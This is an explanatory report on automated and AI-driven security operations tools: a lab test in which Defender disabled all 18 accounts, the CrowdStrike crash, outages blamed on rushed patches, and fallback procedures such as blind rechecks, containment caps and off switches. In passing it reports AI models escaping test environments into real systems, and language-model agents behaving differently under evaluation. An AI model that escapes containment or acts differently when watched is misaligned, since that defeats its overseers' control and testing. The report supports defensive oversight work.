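Enriquez also tested whether an attacker could use an organisation's automatic containment against it. In a laboratory network with 18 accounts, simulated attack activity raised Defender's confidence above the threshold for automatic action. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the administrator's, and nobody could get into the domain, the set of accounts and computers that the organisation managed together.

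Defender's detection of an attack was arguably correct, and there may have been grounds for disabling each account. But while disabling one account loses an employee a morning's work, disabling the last administrator's account may leave the organisation unable to restore any of the others. The earlier formula for deciding when to isolate a device treated the harm from a wrongful action as fixed, whereas here the harm depends on how many accounts the software has already disabled, and which ones. Enriquez criticises these systems for comparing their confidence with a threshold without consistently accounting for the effect on the organisation as a whole.

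Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but a spokesperson told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on, because opting out "materially increases risk" and even a few extra minutes can matter. The spokesperson said customers who want more control should set automation levels for groups of devices and exclude selected users, devices or network addresses, and that they can reverse automatic actions at any time. Reversing them in the laboratory would have required an account that could still sign in to Defender's console. CSO Online does not report whether one existed or how Enriquez restored the network.

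Tuning involves a trade-off, because Defender will not disable an administrator account that a company has excluded from containment, even if an attacker steals it. Tuning also takes expertise. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that automatic containment matters most to organisations with under-resourced security teams. He also warned that if nobody configures it, attackers can use it to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response. A team too small to respond quickly probably also lacks the staff to work out which accounts to exclude.

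The result comes from one small laboratory network, and CSO Online describes no real attack of this kind. The article presents the paper as a warning about Microsoft's new device isolation, but in the laboratory Defender disabled accounts rather than isolating devices, and it was already disabling accounts in spring 2025.

### Four good releases and a crash

On 19 July 2024, an update from CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to The Stack. Companies used CrowdStrike's software to detect and stop attacks, and relied on it to update itself. CrowdStrike in turn relied on an automated check and a good record.

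CrowdStrike's software on each computer receives files of new detection rules between full versions. In February 2024, the company introduced a new type of rule, for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. It tested the new type under heavy load on 5 March and released the first rule of that type the same day. Three more followed in April, and all four worked as expected. On 19 July, the company released two more, and computers started to crash.

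CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the July rules: the test in March, trust in an automated validator, and the success of the four earlier rules ("previous successful IPC Template Instance deployments").

That success was not evidence that the fault was absent. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that rules of the new type had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare them with. In the 12 automated test cases and the four earlier rules, the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. One of the July rules required something specific in that field. The software tried to read a 21st value from beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. The validator had approved the rule because it expected the software to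 supply 21 values.

Four clean releases are a short record. Even if each had been an independent test of the fault, they would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%, by the calculation used earlier for isolations. Each rule had run for months on a huge number of computers, so the record must have looked longer to CrowdStrike, but all of those computers had skipped the 21st field in the same way. The March test skipped it too. Its rule matched every possible value, presumably to put as much load as possible on the computer, so the software never had to check what the value was.

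Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this one failed so obviously that nobody needed special monitoring to notice. That made the failure easier to diagnose but did little to reduce the work of repairing it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many that had already crashed could not start properly, so someone had to go to each machine and delete the file by hand. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

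Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind the latest software, so that other companies would encounter its faults first. This did not protect them, because the setting did not apply to the rule files, which CrowdStrike sent to all customers at once. CrowdStrike has since given customers control over when they receive new rules, and now releases them in stages.

The faulty file did not involve AI. CrowdStrike uses machine-learning models in the same product but describes the rules as separate from them. It is also uncertain how much the good record contributed. Before July 2024, the company ran a full test on the first rule of each type and relied on the validator to check later ones. If engineers were following that procedure, they might have released the July rules without a further test even if the spring's rules had performed worse.

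### A console with nothing on it

In early December 2025, many Microsoft Defender customers lost access to the console that shows them their alerts. Information Security Buzz reports that a sudden rise in traffic overloaded the servers behind it. Some couldn't load the console at all. Others found devices missing or alert pages blank, and many couldn't use the tools for searching their networks for attackers. Microsoft restored the service by adding processing capacity and redirecting traffic.

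A blank alert page is more dangerous than one that fails to load, because an analyst might assume nothing has happened. AI agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues made a similar mistake when they treated a search that returned no results as a sign of safety.

When Information Security Buzz published its report, Microsoft had not explained what caused the surge or how many customers it affected. The only figure for the length of the outage, ten hours, comes from Noelle Murata, an engineer at another company, Xcape. If that figure is right, a team that gets 4,484 alerts a day, the average in the survey cited earlier, would have had about 1,900 new alerts waiting when the outage ended. Ten hours is also about 20 times the average breakout time CrowdStrike reported.

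The report does not cover whether Defender kept protecting devices during the outage. Some of its protection runs on the device and probably continued. If automatic containment also continued, Defender could have isolated a laptop while the security team had no console to find out why or release it. The timer that ends automatic isolation might then have been the only practical way to reconnect the laptop. Microsoft's assurance that customers can reverse automatic actions at any time depends on the console working.

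An outage like this also affects many organisations at once. Defender has 25.8% of the endpoint security market, according to figures from the research firm IDC quoted by Information Security Buzz. Michael Bell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that attackers would want to strike when so many teams couldn't see what was happening on their networks. The Information Security Buzz report doesn't mention any who did.

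### Repairs that outran testing

AI scanners now find flaws so quickly that organisations have far more patches (updates that repair flaws) to install. In November 2026, a series of outages affected Microsoft's office software, American air traffic control, banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency. Officials and executives blamed rushed patches for some of the outages, chiefly those at the banks and the NSA.

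The NSA's internal network for classified information was down on Tuesday 17 November (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). The NSA reported "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" but gave no cause. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the same day that many organisations were patching old systems and that such problems happen when they do. Later that week he linked the outage to patches for PHP, a program used to run websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). The NSA's and Clayton's accounts are compatible, since installing patches is routine maintenance. But a link to PHP patches doesn't establish that AI found the flaws or that anyone skipped a test.

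The accounts of the bank outages are less consistent. On Monday 16 November, customers of several banks had trouble with online accounts and payments. According to Veiga (2026), in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*, JPMorgan Chase attributed the trouble to an isolated software bug in its own systems. The bank said that other banks had slowed down only in transactions with Chase.

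Two days later, the *Washington Sun* reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had given members of Congress a different account, that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. The report relied on three unnamed people, and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that The Next Web had not verified it. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages.

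On 24 November, Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, gave much the same explanation in public, blaming recent banking glitches on real-time security patching connected with AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). This is the most direct evidence about the banks, since Moynihan runs one. His bank had also disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. However, Moynihan's explanation is also fairly flattering, because it makes the bank look diligent. It also isn't clear which outage he meant. Veiga reported that Bank of America's own services were working normally on 16 November, while Forlini lists it among the banks that had outages that week.

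A patch can introduce a bug, so JPMorgan's account and the patching account could both be true. But the bank insisted that the bug was an isolated incident, and none of these statements comes with a technical review like CrowdStrike's. The other outages may have had different causes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they did, and Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that there was no sign of a connection. The headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) therefore goes well beyond the evidence. Even in the *Washington Sun*'s account, the immediate cause was people installing too many patches at once.

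The number of fixes makes the explanation at least plausible. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Stanciuc cites. If each fix independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance that at least one of *n* fixes did so would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 16% for 170 fixes and 75% for 1,400. The failure rate is invented, and no organisation needs every fix that Microsoft publishes, but outages would become much more common even if each fix were as safe as before.

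Haste probably also makes each repair less safe. In The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, which sells automated attack testing, says that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update, because attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as it is known.

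If that is what happened, the organisations' mistake was to act at once on each of their scanners' findings, even if they were right to believe them. A scanner that reads code has little information about what else a repair might break. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. An analyst who approves an isolation request without knowing what depends on the machine is in the same position.

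Many of the repairs could perhaps have waited. Researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about one in 73, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, quoted in The Straits Times. Waiting is riskier than that ratio suggests, because some of the other flaws may have gone unexploited only because people patched them quickly, and nobody knows about every attack. Steinhauer defends the disruption by comparing it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which holds up traffic but is better than a collapse. The comparison is fair for a serious flaw in an exposed system, but it doesn't justify interrupting every system for repairs on the same day.

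Chase expected its services to be working by the end of that Monday, and DiMolfetta reported on 20 November that the NSA's network appeared to be fixed. Neither organisation has publicly explained how it recovered. Engineers may have removed a patch, which would have reopened the flaw, or repaired whatever the patch had broken.

### True alarms that people dismissed

Security teams can also fail by rejecting a correct alert. In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in the desktop app of 3CX, whose phone software many businesses use. Customers received it as a normal update, with a valid digital signature from a supplier they trusted. Some customers whose security products flagged the app asked about the alerts on 3CX's online forum, where several people took them for false positives. About a week after the first reports, 3CX confirmed the breach and told customers to uninstall the app.

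Customers who had told their scanner to ignore the app had also silenced any later alerts about it. No reliable count exists of how many did so, or of how many suffered harm they could have avoided by believing the first alert.

In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the case to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence for their quick verdicts before they close alerts. People made the mistake in 2023, but an agent could easily repeat it. Tsegai and colleagues improved their agents by requiring positive evidence before they dismissed an alert, but a valid signature from a known supplier looks like positive evidence.

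The people who dismissed the alerts had some reason to, because security products sometimes flag trusted software by mistake. A faulty Defender update caused a similar wave of alerts on the evening of 26 November 2025, when Defender began to report malicious activity in PowerShell and svchost, two standard parts of Windows. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* describes repeated warnings on users' screens and, possibly, webcams that stopped working. The problem was widespread the next day and seems to have affected other organisations. Microsoft confirmed the error and corrected it in a later update, which most computers installed automatically.

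Customers could not have told from the number of alerts whether the threat was real. A malicious update from a supplier triggers an alert for every customer with a good scanner, but a bad scanner rule also triggers one for every customer. Customers could have learned more from what the program was doing, such as whether it had started contacting an unfamiliar server.

Even someone who expects a false alarm should usually investigate an alert like the one about 3CX. Suppose only one such wave of alerts in 100 is real, investigating costs $2,000 and missing a real attack costs $500,000. Investigating is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 0.4% ($2,000/$500,000), so the team should investigate all 100. It will find nothing in 99 of them, and each false alarm will make the next investigation seem like a waste of time.

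### Failures and successes that nobody reports

These seven cases can't show how often automated security fails, because they became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such failures are. CrowdStrike could not have hidden the crash of 8.5 million computers. The misread containment of spring 2025 became known because someone who saw it described it in a student paper. If Defender isolates a laptop by mistake and the help desk reconnects it an hour later, people outside the company probably won't hear about it. Public cases therefore overstate the share of failures that affect many machines at once.

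Missed attacks are even harder to find in the record. A real company whose AI closed every alert about an attack, as Gemini 4 sometimes did in Canale's simulation, would have no incident to report until the attackers did visible damage. Investigators might then trace the attack to a stolen password and never find the alerts the AI had closed weeks earlier. That may be why none of the seven cases involves AI wrongly closing an alert, although the tests suggest such errors are common.

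Successes often go unrecorded too, because a company has little to announce when software isolates an infected laptop and the attack stops there. A vendor may still publicise an impressive case, as Microsoft did with QNET.

Suppose a product correctly isolates 10,000 devices in a year, wrongly isolates 100, and dismisses alerts about 50 real attacks. The public might hear about only one success in the vendor's marketing, one wrongful isolation that stopped work at a hospital, and one missed attack that led to a lawsuit. Nobody could work out from those three stories that the product was right about 99% of the devices it isolated, or that it missed 50 attacks.

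## Monitoring and fallback procedures

A security team can prepare for most of the failures described so far, but must do much of the work before giving the tool any authority. The table lists the main procedures in the order a team would build them. "Advised" marks procedures that official bodies recommend without offering evidence that they work.

| Procedure | Support |
|---|---|
| Trial run without authority | Advised |
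| Authority widened in stages | Advised; Canale tested limits on closing alerts in simulation |
| Blind rechecks of closed alerts | Tested indirectly, in Microsoft's phishing trial |
| Planted attacks | Advised |
| Tracking reversals and drift | Advised |
| Retesting after updates | Inferred from the CrowdStrike crash |
| Labels on automatic actions | Inferred from the misread containment of spring 2025 |
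| Caps on containment, emergency accounts | Inferred from Enriquez's laboratory test |
| Exclusions, automatic release | Available in products, with known drawbacks |
| Off switch, independent access | Advised; inferred from the console outage of December 2025 |
| Written procedures, drills | Advised |

### A trial run without authority

At first, the tool records its verdicts and the actions it would take, while analysts triage the same alerts by hand without seeing its output. The team then compares the two sets of results and passes disagreements to a senior analyst. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) recommends a limited trial of this general kind before an organisation commits to software that automates responses. The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with partners including CISA, the US cyber defence agency.

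Independent verdicts are easiest to collect before the tool starts closing alerts, because analysts still produce them as part of their normal work. After that, each one takes an analyst about ten extra minutes. The tool and the analysts can agree and both be wrong. Analysts working without AI missed about a fifth of the attacks in Microsoft's phishing trial, so a senior analyst should also examine some alerts that both judged benign.

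A trial can also train the software on an intruder's activity. Many products need at least several weeks to learn what normal activity looks like on a network. ASD's ACSC warns that if an intruder is already there, the organisation may accept the intruder's activity as normal.

Some products can't run without the authority to act on their own. Defender's "semi" setting, for example, still contains devices without waiting for a person's approval. The nearest substitute for running such a product without authority is to first give it authority over only a small group of devices, such as the IT department's own laptops.

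The main drawback is that the team gets no faster containment during the trial. The decision is harder for small teams, which get conflicting advice. ASD's ACSC advises that automated response is usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team, because badly configured software may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and isolate systems. But Ullrich of the SANS Institute argued that automatic containment matters most to under-resourced teams. Both are probably right, and a small firm may do best to pay an outside specialist to configure the software and then limit it to laptops.

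### Widening and withdrawing authority

In *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, CISA, ASD's ACSC and four other agencies recommend giving agents more autonomy in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it or take it back (CISA, 2026). They don't specify which results should trigger either decision, so a team has to choose its own conditions. The table gives one possible set.

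| Stage | What the tool may do | Condition for the next stage | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record what it would do | Ten proposed laptop isolations, all confirmed | – |
| 2 | Isolate laptops at night | Staff have released a device by hand in a drill | Three wrongful isolations in a batch of 30 |
| 3 | Isolate laptops at any hour | Blind rechecks and planted attacks meet the team's targets | The same |
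| 4 | Close a few well-understood types of alert | A separate trial on servers | A missed attack of one of those types |
| 5 | Block chosen ports on servers, with approval | – | Any unplanned loss of an essential service |

By the earlier calculations, a company needs only a short track record before letting the tool isolate laptops, but a very long one before letting it close alerts that no one has read. Ten correct isolations out of ten put the tool's precision at 74% or better, with 95% confidence, and a company with 40 isolations a year would reach ten in three months. Many managers would still let the tool close alerts first, because that seems less drastic than disconnecting someone.

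The fallback condition should rarely trigger for a good tool but usually trigger for a bad one. A tool with 99% precision will make three or more mistakes in 30 isolations only 0.3% of the time, while one whose precision has fallen to 80% will do so 96% of the time. But at 40 isolations a year, a batch of 30 takes nine months, so the team also needs to react at once to a sudden cluster of mistakes.

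It helps to write these conditions down before the tool has a track record. After a year of good results, a manager can easily explain away a third wrongful isolation, particularly if the night shift that would replace the tool no longer exists.

### Rechecking closed alerts without the AI's verdict

Somebody has to check the alerts the tool closes for missed attacks. Each week, the team draws a random sample of these alerts, removes the AI's verdict and explanation, and mixes the sample into the ordinary queue so that analysts don't know which alerts they are rechecking.

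Hiding the AI's verdict from analysts has the best experimental support of any procedure here. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed far more of the AI's false negatives when they could see its verdict, although the order of the emails may have contributed to the difference. They weren't rechecking old alerts, as they would be here, but hiding the verdict takes almost no effort.

Rechecking 25 alerts a week at ten minutes each takes about 217 hours a year. If reviewers find no attacks among those 1,300 alerts, the team can be 95% confident that attacks make up no more than about one in 430 closed alerts. That limit rises to one in 360 if reviewers miss 17% of the attacks they see, as analysts without the verdict did in the trial. Both limits are far above the one in 2,500 that the earlier example required, so a modest random sample can reveal that a tool is failing badly but can't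 show that it is good enough.

A team can find more missed attacks by rechecking the alerts most likely to contain them. The AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often dismissed attacks after a search returned nothing, so those dismissals are an obvious place to start. Suppose a tool closes 10,000 alerts a month and misses 12 attacks among them, ten of which are in the 1,000 alerts it closes after an empty search. Rechecking 100 alerts a month at random would find a missed attack about once every eight months, while rechecking 100 of those closed after an empty search would find about one a month. Some of the sample should stay random, in case the team is wrong about where the missed attacks are.

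Analysts also need to recheck alerts while the evidence still exists. As a starting point, ASD's ACSC suggests keeping security logs for at least a year and contextual logs for 90 days. An analyst who rechecks an alert from four months ago may therefore be unable to find out what else the device was doing.

### Planting attacks

Rechecking closed alerts takes a lot of work because so few of them are attacks. When the team stages attacks itself, every case it checks is an attack. If a tool detects all of 59 staged attacks, the team can be 95% confident that the tool's recall is at least 95% for attacks of that kind.

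A test result applies only to the kind of attack tested. ASD's ACSC recommends regular exercises that repeat well-known techniques, such as copying passwords from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, or scanning the network from inside. Repetition lets a team see whether detection is improving. The guidance also recommends occasional tests with new methods. These matter because a tool can do well on familiar attacks and miss most others, as Canale's detection software did.

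A team can also test its reviewers by planting closed alerts that contain a known attack among the blind rechecks. If reviewers find no other missed attacks in a week, that is much stronger evidence that there were none when they caught four of the five planted ones. The planted cases might also keep reviewers attentive, but this is a guess.

Staged attacks have side effects. The software may isolate an employee's laptop. When Prinos and Brush repeated their attacks, alerts from earlier ones may have changed how Defender responded. Attacking a test machine avoids isolating an employee's laptop, but the attack may look artificial. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents built on language models may behave differently during evaluations, so a good score on an obvious test is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a real attack.

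Someone outside the shift should keep a list of what the team has planted and when. Otherwise, an analyst who finds a real intruder may mistake the activity for another exercise.

### Reversals, drift and updates

A reversal is a verdict or action of the tool that staff overturn, such as an isolation they lift because the laptop was clean. Reversals are easy to count because the console logs automatic actions, but a falling count may mean either that the tool has improved or that people have stopped checking it. Planting errors for reviewers to find helps show which is happening. If reversals halve while reviewers still catch the planted errors, the tool has probably improved, but if reviewers miss them, the team has a problem with its checking.

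A team can notice drift by tracking the number of alerts from each detection rule, the share the AI closes, and the share of its searches that return nothing. A sudden fall in alerts deserves as much attention as a rise. ASD's ACSC points out that a failed query often returns no report, which people can mistake for having nothing to report, and advises organisations to detect when systems stop producing logs.

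As a simple precaution, a security team can create a harmless event every hour that should always raise an alert. If the alert doesn't arrive, something between the device and the console has broken. During the Defender outage of December 2025, a team using this test would have known that its blank alert page was a fault, provided that something other than the console was checking for the hourly alert.

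An update can make much of a tool's record irrelevant. Tsegai and colleagues found that changing only the model behind an agent can make the agent far better or worse. A team can keep a fixed set of past alerts with known answers and run each new version on it before giving that version any authority. Each retest on a set of 60 attacks and 200 harmless alerts would cost about $29, at AIDA's cost of 11 cents an alert. Building the set would cost more, because an analyst who spent ten minutes confirming each answer would need about 43 hours. The set also goes out of date as attackers change their methods.

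Vendors don't always let customers retest a tool before an update takes effect. Microsoft says it validates new detectors for attack disruption before release, deploys them in stages, and has experts review the AI's decisions. These measures are sensible, but a vendor's tests can miss the same problem its product does, as CrowdStrike's did when every test skipped the 21st field. Customers who can't hold back an update can still run a few test attacks soon after it arrives and stop the tool from closing alerts until they have the results.

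### Labelling automatic actions

In spring 2025, analysts mistook restrictions imposed by Defender for an attacker's work, although Defender's console labels such incidents. A label is useful only where people first notice the effect of the action, which may be on an employee's screen, in a help-desk ticket or in a second system where the company copies its alerts. The label should show which software acted, when and why, and who can reverse the action. Microsoft also includes its attack disruption tags in notification emails to customers who subscribe, which is an easy way to reach the help desk.

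Labels create a small risk because attackers can fake one to tell users that the security team has isolated their laptop and that they should call a certain number. Analysts should therefore confirm each action in the software's own log instead of relying on the label.

### Caps on containment

A containment cap limits how many devices or accounts the software can cut off in a given period before a person must decide whether it should continue. In Enriquez's laboratory test, a cap of five would have left 13 of the 18 accounts working, though the administrator's might not have been among them. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rate limits for agents, but mainly to interrupt runaway tasks. No one seems to have tested a cap on containment.

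A cap limits the software's response to a real outbreak. If malicious code is spreading to 200 laptops and the software stops after isolating 20, the other 180 stay connected. An attacker who knows about the cap could use it up by triggering isolations on unimportant machines before attacking important ones.

With a soft cap on automated isolation, the software pauses when it reaches the limit and calls the person on duty, who makes one decision for the whole batch. If nobody answers within, say, ten minutes, the software continues isolating laptops. Some attackers can do serious damage in ten minutes, so the team has to weigh that risk against the harm of disconnecting half the company by mistake. For administrators' accounts, the software should stay paused if nobody answers, because continuing risks a complete lockout.

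### Emergency accounts and exclusions

An emergency account has full administrative rights and is exempt from automatic containment. Nobody uses it for daily work. The firm might have two, each with its own safe for the password and physical security key, so that one fire or lost key doesn't make both unusable.

An exclusion also protects an attacker who steals the emergency account, so teams usually set an alarm for every login to it. This alarm can have unusually few false positives, because the account has legitimate uses only in emergencies and planned drills. The team should also test the accounts regularly, since an exclusion may cover less than the team expects. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* states that exclusions don't apply to responses triggered by custom detections, which are customer-written rules. A firm could therefore exclude its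 emergency account from attack disruption and still have one of its own rules disable it.

Excluding a critical server from automated response is riskier, because the server is in constant use and an alarm on every login would go off too often to be useful. Microsoft advises customers to turn off automated response for only a limited number of devices. Excluding a range of network addresses is riskier still. Defender can automatically block the addresses of malicious devices the customer doesn't manage, but it won't block such a device if it obtains an address in an excluded range.

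For servers that the whole network depends on, blocking only some ports, Microsoft's narrower option, may be better than excluding those servers altogether. The team should decide this before an incident. Saul (2026) runs the incident response team for Amazon Web Services customers. In slides for a workshop held by the US standards institute NIST, Saul recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what the organisation can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

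Each exclusion needs an owner and an end date, or the exclusion list will only grow. The team should also set an alert for any change to it. Microsoft lets anyone with the Security Administrator role or higher add an exclusion, so an attacker who obtains that role can exempt their own account.

### Automatic release

The right length for an isolation timer depends mostly on staffing. If the software isolates a laptop at 10 p.m. and releases it after five hours, the attacker is back on the network at 3 a.m., perhaps six hours before an analyst arrives. A firm without a night shift needs a timer that runs past the start of the working day, or one that calls somebody before it expires.

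NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) suggests considering how long a containment measure should last when choosing it. Its examples are an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks, and a permanent solution. Recording how long each isolation should last would help the next shift, who otherwise have to guess whether a laptop still needs to be offline.

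### Switching the tool off and working without it

An off switch is a prepared way to stop the tool's automatic actions quickly. The person on duty should be able to use it without a manager's permission, but turning the tool back on should require a second person and a retest. The team should also be able to stop one action without stopping the rest. In Defender, changing the setting for one group of devices is quicker than opening a support case to turn attack disruption off entirely. Stopping new isolations does not release devices that are already isolated, so the team needs a separate procedure for that.

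An attacker could also use a prepared off switch to disable the company's defences, so using it should alert several people at once.

To work without the tool, the team also needs printed phone numbers, a recent offline list of devices and their owners, the emergency accounts, and one or two spare laptops in a locked cupboard. If a laptop can't reach the service that would release it from isolation, a technician has to visit it. NIST lists physical security staff among those who may help in an incident, because the machine may be in a locked office. A spare laptop without the security software isn't affected by the software's mistakes, but it also lacks its protection, so it should stay switched off until someone needs it.

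Written procedures save time when nobody remembers the manual method. NIST advises organisations to consider documenting their responses to the most common incidents, and to maintain procedures for urgent work, such as rebuilding the main login system. It also notes that people choosing containment actions manually may decide faster if criteria already exist.

Staffing limits what any procedure can achieve. If a tool handles 150 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes by hand, doing the same work manually takes 25 hours. Two analysts on eight-hour shifts can read only 96 of the alerts. A fallback plan that tells them to triage everything manually will fail by the first afternoon, so the plan has to state which types of alert they read first and which they leave. Outside help may also be unavailable, because an outage at a large vendor affects many of a specialist firm's customers on the same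 day.

A team can test these procedures with a simple drill in which analysts triage by hand for half a day every quarter. For two analysts, that takes 32 hours a year. The software can keep isolating devices during the drill while the analysts triage other alerts without seeing its verdicts, and the results can count towards the blind rechecks. The flight simulations offer only slight support for drills, and how often analysts need to practise is unknown.

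### A wrongful mass isolation at a firm of 2,000 devices

In a hypothetical example, a firm has 1,800 laptops and 200 servers, and its security software automatically isolates only laptops. At 09:00, the software receives a faulty detection rule that matches an expenses program employees open at the start of the day. It isolates 20 laptops a minute, with no cap.

| Time | What happens | What made it possible |
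|---|---|---|
| 09:08 | The help desk, with a dozen callers reporting the same message, calls the shift lead | Labels on screens; a rule for when to call |
| 09:12 | The lead, whose own laptop is offline, logs in from a spare one | Spare laptop; emergency account |
| 09:20 | The lead stops automatic isolation of laptops, with 400 already isolated | Off switch for a single action |
| 09:20–10:00 | Analysts examine ten laptops and look for other signs of an attack | Written checklist |
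| 10:00 | The lead releases ten laptops and watches them | Release procedure |
| 10:15–11:00 | The lead releases 350 more in four batches | List of which teams come first |
| 11:00–13:00 | Five technicians visit the 40 laptops that can't reach the release service | Offline list of devices; local scripts |

The hardest decision comes between 09:20 and 10:00, when the analysts must judge whether four hundred isolations from one rule point to a faulty rule or a malicious update to the expenses program, as happened with 3CX. A valid signature on the program does little to rule out a malicious update. The analysts compare the flagged file with the copy the firm installed a month earlier, check whether the program has contacted an unfamiliar server, and ask the vendor whether other customers have the same problem. They also look for unrelated alerts, because a real intruder could benefit from the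 confusion.

In this case the file hasn't changed for a month and has contacted only its usual server. An attack is therefore unlikely but still possible, so the lead first releases ten laptops rather than 400. NIST likewise recommends checking restored systems for signs of compromise, restoring essential services in the right order, and monitoring systems after they return.

Employees lost about 640 hours of work. If the firm had waited for a five-hour timer, they would have lost 2,000, assuming the timer worked even on laptops that couldn't reach the release service. A cap of 20 isolations would have stopped the software at 09:01 if the lead had answered the call and told it to wait. With the same investigation, employees would then have lost about 20 hours. But if the attack had been real and the lead had taken five minutes to approve further isolations, the cap would have left about 100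 laptops connected for up to five minutes longer than without it.

Automatic isolation is still off at 13:00, so the recovery isn't over. The vendor corrects the rule that evening, and the next morning the team checks that the software ignores the expenses program and still reacts to a staged attack. Until then, analysts isolate laptops by hand and one stays on call overnight. The firm's risk of a real attack may well be higher that night than it was on Tuesday morning, so the team shouldn't put off the retest once everyone's laptop works again.

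### What official guidance covers

Governments have published a good deal of relevant advice, but little of it addresses a security tool that wrongly isolates a device or closes a real alert.

NIST's guidance on incident response distinguishes between recommendations, which organisations should follow, and considerations, which they should think about. It lists automatic containment, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised device to a separate network, only as a consideration. It recommends letting staff choose and carry out containment by hand, either instead of or in addition to automatic containment. A firm can therefore follow this advice without ever automating isolation, but not if it has lost the ability to isolate a laptop manually.

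The 2025 guidance from ASD's ACSC warns that missed attacks are a significant risk because teams may come to rely on the software's alerts. It also warns that organisations may need several full-time staff to configure and maintain these systems, far more than many firms expect when they buy a product to save labour.

NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026, after AI models had escaped from several companies' test environments and broken into real systems. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies write that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. They cover controls, staff readiness, monitoring, checks on the monitors, evidence, shutting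 down unwanted activity, verifying containment before restarting an agent, and three kinds of reporting.

A SOC can borrow much of this, including the drills and the mechanisms for stopping an agent quickly. But the document defines an incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits on its task. If an agent is allowed to isolate laptops and isolates the wrong one, that mistake is within those limits, so the definition excludes it. It also excludes actions that result from prompt injection.

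*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also caution against relying solely on AI to monitor AI. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, had told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because of the volume of data. SOCs adopted automation for the same reason and will be tempted to use AI to monitor it. A second AI that rechecks closed alerts would be cheap, but it may miss the same attacks if it resembles the first. Johnson also reports that the agencies want executives, once they know the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Involving executives would be too slow for stopping a faulty isolation rule but reasonable for turning it back on.

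The EU AI Act places few specific duties on these tools. It requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems and expects the people who oversee them to be aware of automation bias. AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as an electricity supply, is high-risk, but under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. Software that only detects attacks and isolates devices at a power company would normally not be high-risk on this basis, even though a wrongful isolation there could interrupt the supply. A product that also controls equipment or assesses employees' performance might still be high-risk.

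### Whether a person should approve each action

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents never take high-impact actions without a person's approval, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need it. They also advise organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out using a language-model agent for most of a SOC's work.

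One objection to human approval is that people are too slow. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 CISA warned about AI attack tools that increase the speed and scale of intrusions without changing the techniques. The practical message is in the headline of Eddy (2026), *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. CISA also co-wrote the advice on human approval, so it wants both faster containment and more oversight.

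The number of requests may be a bigger problem for approval than the time each one takes. An analyst who takes five minutes to consider a request answers well within the 29-minute average breakout time. But if 20 requests arrive at once, the analyst answers only the first five within 29 minutes, and the last one waits 100 minutes. Hiring more analysts helps, but an attacker with automated tools can add targets more cheaply than a company can hire.

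The other objection is that approval becomes a formality. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial spent longer on emails that the AI flagged as malicious, yet confirmed 54% of the planted false alarms. They also rejected 12% of the real attacks, so approval can do harm even if it takes no time.

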